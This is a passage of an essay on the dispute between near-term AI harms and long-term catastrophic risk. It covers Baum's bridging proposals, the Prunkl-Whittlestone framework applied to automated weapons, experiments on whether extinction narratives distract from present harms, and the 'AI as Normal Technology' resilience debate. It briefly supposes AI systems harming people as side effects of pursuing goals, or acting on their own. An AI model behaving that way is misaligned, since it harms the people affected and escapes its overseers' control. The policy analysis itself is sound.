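The disagreement is also about values. Baum notes that the people most concerned about the distant future often start from the principle that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. Opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle, but the principle can make a biased court system look unimportant when applied to a future with vastly more people. Someone who thinks we owe more to people alive now, or to the worst off, can reject that conclusion without disputing any forecast about AI.

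### Measures that serve both sides

Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, thought the two camps could avoid much of this argument. He called them "presentists" and "futurists". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) proposed three things that would help both:

- AI researchers should come to see benefiting society as part of their job.
- They should do more technical work on making AI safe. An armed drone that kills civilians and a superintelligent stock trader that attacks people would both be causing harmful side effects while pursuing another goal.
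- Governments should hire people who understand AI and build up experience in regulating it.

In his longer paper, Baum added that it would often be best to start with present problems, since researchers and politicians already cared about them. Habits and institutions tend to last, so those formed through this work would still be there when more advanced AI arrived. He wanted the main division to be between people who develop AI for its effects on society and people who develop it for its intellectual interest.

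The plan works best when the system itself is at fault. The pneumonia program gave advice that its designers and the doctors would all have rejected, and methods for detecting such errors could help with much stronger systems. But Chicago's algorithm might have predicted shootings perfectly and still led the police to harass the people it named, and "Concrete Problems" offered little help with that kind of harm. A foundation with only one grant to give would still have to choose between a sociologist studying the police and a computer scientist studying side effects.

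Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave each camp a reason to follow the other's work. Current policies and research directions could affect what happens much later, while people dealing with immediate problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Price quotes their remark that decisions made now might heavily constrain future ones. For example, if courts get used to risk scores that defendants can't examine, it will be harder to demand explanations from a more capable replacement. This gives futurists a reason to care about the courts, though they might still choose other work that affects the future more.

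### Four questions about automated weapons

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the names of the two camps caused part of the trouble. "Near-term" and "long-term" mix together how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. An issue can fall anywhere on each of these four scales. Automated weapons, which people usually call a near-term issue, cover a wide range on all of them:

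| Question | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | A drone that recognises vehicles | A system that plans a whole campaign |
| When do the effects occur? | Civilians die in a mistaken strike today | Governments become readier to go to war over several decades |
| How certain are they? | Image recognition sometimes fails in smoke | Two countries' automated defences might turn a false alarm into a battle |
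| How extreme are they? | A few deaths | A war between nuclear powers |

Existing AI can have extreme and lasting effects. Cheap drones with simple software, for example, could change warfare for generations. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* makes the related point that military AI may change governments' strategic calculations even in peacetime.

Separating the questions also helps show when the two camps would support the same policy. A rule that a person must approve every strike could prevent some mistaken killings and also slow an accidental escalation. Better image recognition might save civilians, which would appeal to someone worried mainly about civilian deaths this year, but it might be less welcome to someone worried about a larger war because it could also make the weapons more attractive and speed up an arms race.

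Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that some remaining disagreements concern values, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and others concern facts, such as how fast AI will improve. Their scheme can't settle either kind, but it makes them harder to confuse. They also worry that the usual labels lead researchers to neglect the long-term effects of existing AI, such as lasting inequality or changed expectations of privacy.

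### Is there evidence of distraction?

Hoes and Gilardi ran the most direct test of the distraction claim, published nine years after Crawford made it, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

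The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

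In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its published figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a real fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

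This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't measure the effect of years of news coverage. People can also rate two problems as equally serious, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

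The evidence on governments is less systematic. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, which emphasised existential risk, is a better example for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but readers can check the examples.

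A bigger problem is that rising attention to present harms doesn't rule out distraction. If attention grew by half after ChatGPT's release, it might have grown more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since work such as cleaning biased text out of training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The effect on funding is just as hard to establish. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in 2023. The second grant was almost four times as large per year, and it came after months of headlines about human extinction from AI. This doesn't fit the simple claim that one cause takes money from the other, but a few grants can't show what donors would otherwise have done.

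According to Baum, people who care most about the far future compare advanced AI with nuclear war and global warming, not with biased algorithms. If so, most of the money that Open Philanthropy and similar donors were spending on superintelligence when Crawford was writing would probably not have gone to her causes otherwise. Superintelligence had not taken over the 2016 White House events that Crawford and Calo helped to organise either, since many speakers there emphasised short-term issues.

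Talk of extinction may not even hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not led to sustained public action and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have practical experience of such messages but also a stake in the conclusion.

Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three risks out of 24 that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the leading concern was far from a consensus, at about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random. The five-year limit excludes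 fears about later systems.

### Resilience before superintelligence

The best current case for a different priority comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and it doesn't depend on the claim that superintelligence distracts from present harms. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society but remain a tool, as electricity and the internet did. In slides about the work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", because organisations have to change before they can make full use of a new technology.

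In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that society should get better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whatever its cause. For example, a hospital that repairs its software quickly and keeps offline copies of its records is safer both from a criminal using AI and from an AI acting on its own. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave defenders with weaker tools.

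Their argument applies to such drastic measures, not to regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that advanced AI will spread quickly, that the supposed speed limits on progress are not strict, and that controlling AI without aligning it won't be enough. Another critic's *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that the technology is normal, but accepts that the policy advice may be right anyway. It argues that defenders must not fall behind precisely because AI is abnormal.

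Events since the essay appeared partly support each side. The world economy is growing at an ordinary pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic very quickly. An AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators before using its own model, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption are weakest in AI research, where an intelligence explosion would start.

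Narayanan and Kapoor say they can't be certain and are describing what they see as the median outcome. Resilience is a good policy for that outcome, and much of it would help in worse ones. But it assumes that society survives the first disaster and can learn from it. Even if the engineers were right that a shuttle launch had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the median outcome was a safe return, but the crew of *Challenger* still needed someone to act on the warning about the seals.
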